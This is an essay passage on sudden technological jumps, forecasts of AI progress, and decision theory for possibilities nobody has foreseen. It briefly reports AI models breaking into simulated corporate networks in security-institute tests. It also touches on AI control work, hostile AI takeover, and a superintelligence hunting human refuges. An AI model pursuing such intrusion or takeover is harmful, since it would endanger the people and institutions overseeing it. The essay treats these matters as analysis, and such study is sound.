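The reason explosive power jumped in 1945 matters if the atomic bomb is to be a guide to AI. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that people confuse this jump with the abruptness of a chain reaction. Uranium does almost nothing until it reaches a critical mass, then reacts faster than anyone can intervene, and some writers expect a self-improving machine to behave the same way. Chain reactions don't explain the 1945 jump, because ordinary explosives use them too. Explosive power jumped because nuclear energy is vastly more concentrated than chemical energy, and there is no natural energy source in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

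### Big jumps that changed little

Several of the ten events hardly mattered. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month.

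But some of the most important inventions produced no clear jump. The printing press cut the doubling time of book output from 104 years to 43, but the number of books never jumped clearly above its trend. Penicillin did not produce a sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. A large jump is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an event that remakes a society. Grace also notes that jumps often mark the start of faster growth, which may matter more than the jump itself.

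### Farming, industry and a possible third change

Farming and industry each sped up the growth of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. Within each mode, output grows at a constant rate until a faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Output doubled every | Began to dominate |
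|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The last row looks odd, because world output was then doubling only about every 15 years. In Hanson's best fit, the Industrial Revolution is so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it when he revised the paper in 2000.

Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Hanson also counts an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, and hunting grew about 150 times faster than that. If another mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The economy would then double more than twenty times a year.

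In a popular version for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that only an invention that replaces human labour could speed up the whole economy this much, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. He expects a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing the article's current doubling time of 15 years by its speed-up of 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months. The shorter range seems to rely on the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years.

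The method is much worse at giving a date. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. If industry lasts for as many doublings, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of the brain era instead moves the date to about 2075.

The data are the main weakness. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, with only two before 10,000 BC. He calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. For most of history, economists have no record of output and infer it from population, which they also do not know. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examines the 1978 atlas behind many such series and finds that many of its figures are little more than guesses. The atlas often inferred a country's population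 from its authors' view of the country's economy, so using those figures to estimate the economy is circular.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces one widely used set of estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph. His target is a rival to Hanson's account, in which growth sped up continuously. In that account

growth rate = s × y^B,

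where y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an economy whose first doubling took 1,000 years would become infinite after 2,000. Garfinkel found very little support for this pattern before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a single, one-off change of speed fits at least as well.

David Roodman, who had fitted such a curve himself, replied in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the curve reaches infinity for any B above 0. His own estimate is about 0.55, which makes each doubling take about 68 per cent as long as the last. He conceded that growth may well have sped up in bursts, and that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may not help much, but pointed out that Hanson's bursts also lead to an enormous change. AI Impacts' *Historical economic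 growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, so the most recent evidence favours neither curve.

The doubling times for hunting and farming are therefore rough guesses, and the forecast of a two-week doubling time is uncertain because it depends on them. We can still be fairly confident that growth has sped up enormously at least once, and that nobody living a century earlier had any reason to expect it.

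Both changes were gradual for the people who made them, but either could be sudden for their neighbours. Hanson puts the switch to farming at a few thousand years and the switch to industry at a few centuries. Farmers reached Britain by sea around 4000 BC, and ancient DNA suggests that within a few centuries their descendants had almost entirely replaced Britain's hunter-gatherers. By then farming was thousands of years old in the Middle East, but the hunter-gatherers on the British coast may never have heard of it.

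### Smooth scores and sudden results

On several measures, AI has improved as smoothly as almost any technology in AI Impacts' collection. A Swedish association's rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. The record for labelling photographs didn't jump that far in 2012 either, when the program AlexNet won the main competition and its success led much of the field to switch to neural networks.

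A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning, or "thinking", models. Other models have improved by only 6 points a year.

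*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. Five points is about four months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that began with the first reasoning model in September 2024. That trend would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so the record came roughly half a year early. To count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, it would have had to come ten years early, or 140 points above the trend. The rise in the rate of progress from 6 points a year to 14 is a better candidate for a break, and it resembles what happened with the printing press.

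Other measures look much more abrupt. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy...* that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

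Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two of the same models on a different set of simulated attacks, and the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. This is a big improvement, but not a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. On another of Irregular's tests, neither model solved any problems at the highest difficulty level.

The same progress can look gradual by one measure and sudden by another. Another simulated network from the institute, known as AISI, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps in order. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and that the later Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

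A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose that an attacker has to complete 32 steps and stops at its first mistake, and that each new model is half as likely as the last to make a mistake at any step.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
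| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

The average rises by between four and seven steps each time, while the chance of complete success hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. The third and fourth rows happen to be close to the averages of the two Claude models, although a real attacker can often retry a failed step. Small samples exaggerate the effect, because ten attempts by the attacker in the third row would include no complete success about one time in nine. But a network's owner cares mostly about the last column, and anyone watching only that column would have seen little reason to worry until quite late.

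### Crossing an ocean

A threshold explains at least two of the ten large jumps in history, because the technology was already improving before it could do the job being measured. Grace points out that aeroplanes could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed that ocean liners reached a few years later. The first aeroplane could fly only a few hundred feet, but if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, its speed would not have counted as a jump. Speed and range both improved over the next sixteen years, and when an aeroplane could cross 1,600 miles of water nonstop, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

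The intercontinental missile is a purer case. A missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start very fast to get across an ocean at all. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. She thinks someone who had watched rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have forecast this. (The ship in Banks's bay had presumably passed a threshold too, since a navy that runs out of coal a hundred miles short of an island discovers nobody.)

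Something similar could happen with jobs. Hanson's article compares machines to a rising sea and the tasks that people still do best to land of varying height. On a steep shore the sea covers a little more land each year, but on a plateau a small rise floods everything. Suppose the cost of an hour of machine work halves every year. If the workers it competes with earn between $5 and $80 an hour, it undercuts them one after another over four years. If they all earn between $18 and $22, it undercuts all of them within about three and a half months.

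Hanson expected a plateau because he thought the first human-level machines would be copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most things. Today's models are much more uneven, and have so far matched people in particular fields, including mathematics.

A famous conjecture is an all-or-nothing test like the 32-step attack, because an incomplete proof doesn't count. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, a well-known algebra problem, but for nearly thirty years afterwards machines working largely alone had few comparable successes. Then in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is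 false in three or more dimensions, as Terence Tao (July 2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. OpenAI's October release followed, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

AI Impacts' method works poorly on such a record, because when earlier progress is close to zero, any success looks thousands of years early. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves out measures that start from zero when it concludes that jumps of more than ten years are rare. It also reviews the arguments that AI will be an exception and finds them uncompelling, though not decisively so. The proofs are poor evidence against that conclusion, since a steady rise in skill could have produced them, but they are better evidence that a steady rise can still lead to a sudden result.

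### What forecasters expected

The best-documented forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 169-person tournament in 2022 on the risks of the coming century. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, and the rest were mostly specialists. In a September 2025 follow-up, the institute compared their short-term forecasts with what happened.

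One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the specialists 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Across this and three other questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheap faster than it did, so their low forecasts for AI did not simply reflect pessimism about technology.

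In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had bet on the same medal as a test of whether AI would advance in jumps. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put the chance of an AI winning it at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Yudkowsky therefore came out slightly ahead, although neither thought it likely.

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI over much shorter periods. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged for forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The record at the time of the forecast was about 7 per cent. They expected 12.7 per cent, but a Google model scored 50.3.

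AI researchers are not obviously better. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016. The typical respondent expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which they could do by about the end of 2022. Machines would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about six years, and routinely prove theorems worthy of a leading journal in about 43. The year 2022 passed without such a laundry robot, whereas the theorems came more than thirty years early. (Strictly, the question also required the machine to choose which theorems to prove.)

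The researchers have changed their minds quickly. In 2022 their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. But in the same 2023 survey, their date for automating every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view.

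Official estimates have also fallen behind. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete reliably, measured in hours of an expert's time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the earlier projections. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. Anyone who planned a year's defences around the first rate would have expected attackers' models to handle tasks only about half as long as the second rate implies.

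Forecasters have also sometimes expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. The scenario *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, and when its creators checked it in early 2026, measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The record therefore does not show that AI always arrives early. Broadly, forecasters in the 2020s who relied on ordinary caution expected progress to be slower than it was, while those who described a particular dramatic future expected it to be somewhat faster.

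A few long-range forecasts look better than they once did. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5*, a newsletter from June 2026, recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would match people by 2029. Its author thought in graduate school that Kurzweil was an idiot for extrapolating hardware trends, and now finds that view hard to maintain. The period Vinge predicted also runs until 2030.

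### Late, early or never imagined

All of these people had thought of the event, since somebody had written a question about it. A superforecaster who gives a machine a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal has misjudged a probability, like the traders of 1987, whereas the islanders in Banks's story could not have conceived of what happened to them. Forecasting tournaments only record answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, so they can reveal surprise about timing but almost never a failure to conceive of something.

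The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in technology, yet a few people foresaw it. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, thought of a nuclear chain reaction the next year, and patented the idea. In the same month that Szilard had the idea, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of atomic power as moonshine. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb, not even physicists generally thought it possible. Fission was discovered only in 1938, less than seven years before the first test.

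Scientists in Japan also knew the idea of an atomic bomb. The physicist Yoshio Nishina had been running a small atomic project, and within days of the attack he confirmed that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Japanese scientists therefore recognised the largest jump that AI Impacts found, though they had expected it to take longer.

People imagined machine intelligence in advance, as they did the bomb, but the idea is older and far more people know it. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine could pass for human at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran roughly that test and reported in 2024 that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of conversations. Turing foresaw the event, though his date was about a quarter of a century too early.

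Forecasters were much worse at predicting how machine intelligence would develop than where it would lead. The researchers of 2016 were wrong about the order in which machines would master laundry and mathematics, which suggests that they misjudged what is hard for machines as well as the timing. AISI's hardest network is a smaller example. Its builders wanted to learn whether a model could get in, but they had not planted any way in, so they could not have listed the routes that the two Astra models would find.

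## Whether a society can prepare for what it cannot conceive

A common-sense objection to Banks's phrase is that it cannot help anyone plan. People can plan only for events they have thought of, and once they have thought of an event, it is no longer outside their context. Telling a government to prepare for an Outside Context Problem would then give it nothing to act on.

Warnings about superintelligence run into the same difficulty. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, accepts that sceptics can reasonably ask for a detailed account of how such a machine could destroy humanity. But any route that people can already describe in detail does not take superhuman intelligence to find. (This is the physicist who argued in the 1998 debate that prediction does not require certainty.)

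The objection is right that a society cannot plan against a particular method it cannot conceive. Nobody on Banks's island could have designed a defence against rifles. But people often prepare for an effect without knowing what will cause it. A household that stores a week's food can eat it after a flood, a strike or something nobody foresaw. How far such preparation can go depends on what people can work out about possibilities they have not thought of, which is a problem in decision theory.

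### A list with something missing

Decision theorists call this condition unawareness, which means never having thought of a possibility, rather than thinking it unlikely. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, a house buyer who forgets about interest rates is unaware of them, just as early industrialists were unaware of the greenhouse effect. Unawareness does not always lead to a bad choice. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 could have imported coal instead, and they made the better choice for the climate without knowing that the climate was a reason.

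Ordinary probability theory cannot represent unawareness because it starts from a complete list of possibilities. Suppose an islander gives a 70 per cent chance to a quiet year, 20 per cent to a raid by canoe and 10 per cent to a drought. These add up to 100, as they must, so nothing remains for the arrival of a steamship. He has not given the steamship a probability of zero, since that would mean he had considered it and ruled it out.

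The usual rule for learning fails for the same reason. When someone learns that E is true, the new probability of any other claim A should be

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The islander can apply Bayes' theorem to news of canoes because canoes are among the possibilities he already considers. He has no value for P(E), the probability of the evidence, when the evidence is a steamship. If he enters zero, the theorem requires him to divide by zero, so the result is undefined.

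Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a list of possibilities can grow. A person can add an entry that rules out all the old ones, or split an old entry into more specific ones. If the islander's list had included "strong strangers come by sea", he would only have had to split that entry when the steamship came. He would still have been astonished, but any plans he had made for strong strangers might have helped somewhat.

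### Fifteen megatons

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the predicted yield was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) puts the excess at about 600 times the energy of the Hiroshima explosion.

The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. According to Brookings, 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the atom splits and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers thought the lithium-7, more than half of the total, would be inert or nearly so. They expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes most of a second to decay, and by then the explosion would be over. But the very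 fast neutrons from a fusion explosion also split lithium-7 and produce tritium, so the lithium-7 acted as fuel too.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, records that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

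The range of 4 to 8 megatons reflected the designers' uncertainty about everything in their calculation. The actual yield exceeded their best guess by 9 megatons, four and a half times the margin they had allowed. They could not have widened the range to account for lithium-7 without first suspecting that it might react. This was a mild case of unawareness, because they knew the lithium-7 was there and understood nuclear reactions better than almost anyone alive. An islander would have lacked far more of the knowledge needed to imagine a steamship.

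Physicists had already studied a far worse possibility in 1946, that a hydrogen bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that their mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

### Something else

The simplest repair is to add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. The islander could trim his other probabilities and keep 5 per cent for whatever he has not thought of. When the steamship appeared, he would take its probability out of that 5 per cent, and the ordinary rules would still work. De Canson defends this approach in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that becoming aware of something means learning to tell apart possibilities one had previously lumped together, and that standard probability theory can describe this without amendment.

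Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense for a list of possibilities to include a catch-all for literally everything else. To know what "everything else" covers, a person would need the full set of possibilities to subtract the listed ones from. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for a broad class of surprises that she suspects she may later be able to describe. People use vague entries like this all the time, as when a cyclist allows for "some unusual road incident" without listing an attack by magpies.

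The harder problem is what probability and value to give the entry. One of Steele and Stefánsson's examples is solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Suppose a government expects a benefit of 10 units in every case it can foresee, and gives unforeseen consequences a probability of 5 per cent. If it values those consequences at −100, the scheme's expected value is

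0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

so it should go ahead. If it values them at −300, the result is −5.5 and it should not. The answer changes at −190, and the government has no evidence about which side of −190 to choose.

However, if the government favours the scheme in every case it has thought of and still refuses to try it, an observer can infer that it is treating the unknown cases as very bad. This shows that its caution can be consistent, but not that it is justified.

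Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule for people who can predict how a discovery would affect their confidence. If a minister thinks that further research is equally likely to leave her 90 per cent or 30 per cent confident that the scheme is safe, she should be 60 per cent confident now. She can apply the rule without knowing what the researchers will find, but she needs some idea of how their findings would change her mind, and the islanders had none.

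### Making room for a discovery

A different answer leaves the original list alone and says how to revise it once somebody discovers a new possibility. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the new possibility should take its share from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios among the old ones stay fixed. Suppose someone gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, then discovers a third and gives it 0.25. The first two now have to share 0.75, so they become

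0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

The first is still one and a half times as likely as the second. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If it got 0.5, the others would fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio between them would be the same.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that becoming aware of a new possibility sometimes ought to change the relative probabilities of those you had already considered. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This makes it more likely that the two are merely good friends, because it explains the evidence that had pointed to an affair.

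The same thing could have happened at Castle Bravo. Suppose a physicist had thought a yield of 4 to 6 megatons was as likely as one of 6 to 8, and a colleague then suggested that lithium-7 might react. The physicist should now assign some probability to yields above 8 megatons, and reverse Bayesianism would keep the two original ranges equally likely. But even a weak reaction would add energy, so 6 to 8 should now seem more likely than 4 to 6.

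A defender of the rule can say that in such cases the physicist first becomes aware of the possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since nothing new has happened to prompt it. They seem to be right about Bravo, where anyone who understood the suggestion would immediately see which way it pushed the yield. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since loosened the original theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities.

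Reverse Bayesianism works best when a discovery has no bearing on the possibilities people had already considered, and an event that overturns a society's view of the world rarely meets that condition. Reverse Bayesianism also applies only after the discovery, and by then Banks's islanders were already subjects of an emperor.

### Whether surprises cancel out

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that someone who cares equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times can't justify preferring any action to any other on the basis of its consequences. He rejects the view that we can ignore unknown possibilities because they are as likely to help as to harm.

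One of his examples is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose a campaigner realises that winning sympathy for AIs might help hostile ones take over. She now has to decide how much more, if at all, she should expect other unpleasant surprises. That depends on how people come to think of some possibilities and not others, which nobody understands well. People who are keen to act may mostly notice reasons for acting, and everyone is more likely to think of what interests them and their friends. People therefore know about a biased sample of possibilities, but do not know the direction of the bias.

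DiGiovanni uses ranges instead of single numbers. He guesses that work on AI control, which aims to stop an AI from doing harm even if its goals are bad, could lower the probability of a lasting AI takeover by up to 2 percentage points or raise it by up to 1. It could raise the probability if control measures made AI companies complacent. He admits that he made these numbers up, and argues that nobody has good grounds for narrower ones. Once he includes the effects on other possible futures, the work is good on some reasonable estimates and bad on others, so he thinks an impartial altruist should suspend judgement.

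In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) answers many critics. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think unawareness is no greater a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since people lack information in both cases and can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people at least know which outcomes they are weighing. Another objection is that his argument would also rule out everyday decisions, which always have some unforeseen effects. He answers that people understand everyday matters well enough that their choices do not depend on how they fill in the missing details.

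In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, ran a competition for critiques of his argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can rule out some actions even if they cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the idea.

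| Action | Expected value on one reasonable view | Expected value on another |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Nobody can say whether A is better than B, but the coin toss beats C on both views, which is a reason not to choose C. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, admired the argument but did not change their minds much, and they withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. One judge objected that A might be the best action on one view and terrible on another, so being best on some view is only a weak reason to choose it.

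DiGiovanni's argument has less force for a society trying to survive, because survival is a much narrower goal than the good of the whole cosmos. Islanders can decide to store grain without knowing whether it makes the universe better. But the exception for everyday decisions covers only things people understand, and the islanders did not understand the ship. Their safest preparations would therefore have been ones that relied on things they did understand, such as hunger, loyalty and fear.

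### One in thirty

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that unforeseen human-made risks have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. This is the same as his figure for engineered pandemics and a third of his figure for AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen risks.

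Ord asks readers to imagine asking scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks in his book, including nuclear war. This is good evidence that today's list is also incomplete, but weaker evidence for his figure of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks, because none of the dangers they would have missed has yet ended civilisation. We can learn from history how often people discover such dangers, but not how often the dangers prove fatal, since nobody would be left to record it. Ord's 2024 essay *The Precipice Revisited* discusses how several known risks have changed but gives no new figure for unforeseen ones.

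Ord's estimate is still useful for deciding how much attention unforeseen risks deserve. Even if it is ten times too high, the true risk is 1 in 300, more than three times his estimate for nuclear war. His figure also leaves out any Outside Context Problem that, like the steamship, does not threaten humanity as a whole.

### Protection without a diagnosis

Karim Jebari (2015) argued in *Existential Risks* that neither decision theory with a fixed list of outcomes nor standard risk analysis can handle extinction events that nobody has foreseen. He proposed borrowing two practices from engineering safety that work without knowing what will go wrong. Engineers build a bridge to carry several times its expected load, and they put several independent barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. If the planners of Castle Bravo had doubled the top of their predicted range, they would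 have prepared for 16 megatons, enough to cover the real yield even though nobody had considered lithium-7.

Nielsen uses fire to make a similar case for general protection. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, mostly on making the surroundings safer, since nobody can make a match that lights only harmless fires. Fire-resistant walls and alarms work whether the cause is a match, a faulty cable or an arsonist, but they do nothing about a flood. General measures like these protect against many causes of a familiar kind of harm, but an Outside Context Problem may bring a kind nobody has seen before.

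Scenario planning can help people decide which kinds of harm to prepare for. Planners pick the few factors that matter most and combine their extreme values. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this works well if later discoveries only fill in details of scenarios the planners already have. The islanders could have asked whether strangers would be strong or weak and whether they would want to trade or to rule, which gives four scenarios. The steamship belongs in the one where the strangers are strong and want to rule. The islanders' priests could have discussed that scenario for years without knowing anything about steam.

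Some kinds of general resilience would have helped the islanders more than others. Stored food would have done little against rifles, and it might have fed the Emperor's men, as the Incas' roadside storehouses fed the Spaniards and their allies. Having several leaders who could replace one another would have been more useful, because the newcomers could not then have taken control by capturing one. The best preparation was probably to free their enslaved neighbours, who had good reason to side with the newcomers, as many of Moctezuma's subjects did. The islanders already had the concepts they needed to do this, though they might not have wanted to.

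Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people living in them at all times, so that some of humanity could survive a catastrophe whatever its cause. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?*, doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much. Submarine crews, government bunkers and remote peoples already provide some of the same protection, and a refuge helps only in the narrow range of disasters that would kill everyone outside it and nobody inside. An unforeseen disaster might fall in that range, but a hostile superintelligence probably would not, since it could search for the refuge.

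A refuge in the hills might have kept some islanders free for a time, as Vilcabamba did for some of the Incas. But the islanders were not facing extinction, and a few families hiding there could not have preserved the temples, the alliances or most of what made the tribe a society.

### Buying time

Machine intelligence does not come from outside, and this matters in practice insofar as people can, at least in principle, slow the development of something they are building themselves. The islanders could not slow a ship whose builders lived across the ocean.

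The main argument for slowing down is that defences depend on institutions, which change slowly. Nielsen thinks superintelligence could find new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have. The treaty that banned most nuclear tests came nine years after the Castle Bravo test. If technology moved ten times as fast, governments would have to negotiate such a treaty in about eleven months to keep up. Nielsen also wants AI to help increase what he calls "the supply of safety", so he is not relying on delay alone.

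Biology offers a precedent. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to postpone some gene-splicing experiments until they had discussed the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and allowed most of the work to resume under safety rules. They did not know exactly what they were afraid of, and the worst of it never happened. But they were a small community with little money at stake, whereas AI companies and governments fear that a rival will not stop, as Vinge predicted. Slowing down also delays any benefits, including new defences. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, that "for progress there is no cure". He thought people could rely only on "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

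Extra time helps only if people use it, and Japan's government did little with the Dutch warning that Perry was coming. Once the Emperor's ship had anchored, the islanders might have gained a few months by asking the holy men for lengthy instruction in their religion. The delay would have helped if they had also sent someone to find out whether the Emperor had enemies.

A society can also use time to keep its options open. Suppose an irreversible project has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, so a cautious government would reject it. If the government can lose 2 units by waiting until it knows which outcome to expect, it can go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value rises to 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting helps only if the bad outcome becomes visible before the project starts; otherwise the government loses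 the 2 units and learns nothing.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. People can leave some of these decisions until more capable AI can advise them, but not those that somebody else may make first or that take years to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want early work on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and on rules for digital minds and for resources in space.

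This advice depends partly on knowing which decisions are coming, and nobody can sort an unimagined problem into "now" or "later". Preventing a seizure of power is the item least affected by this. Whatever the problem turns out to be, if one group controls everything, everyone will suffer from its mistakes. If power is spread more widely, some people may try a different response, which others can copy. However, a divided society may also be slower to act, or some of its members may ally with a newcomer. Spreading power within a society that can still cooperate would avoid this, but is much harder to arrange.

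Keeping options open would probably have helped the islanders more than a refuge. They could have kept up friendly contact with distant peoples, avoided swearing loyalty to the first Emperor who asked, and looked for a rival power that sold rifles, as Menelik did. Like Lear's radical hope, these steps don't require a clear idea of the future, but they do require knowing that there is somebody else to deal with. If the islanders had used some of the spare labour that went into temples to build seagoing canoes, they might have reached one of the Emperor's other islands before his ship arrived.
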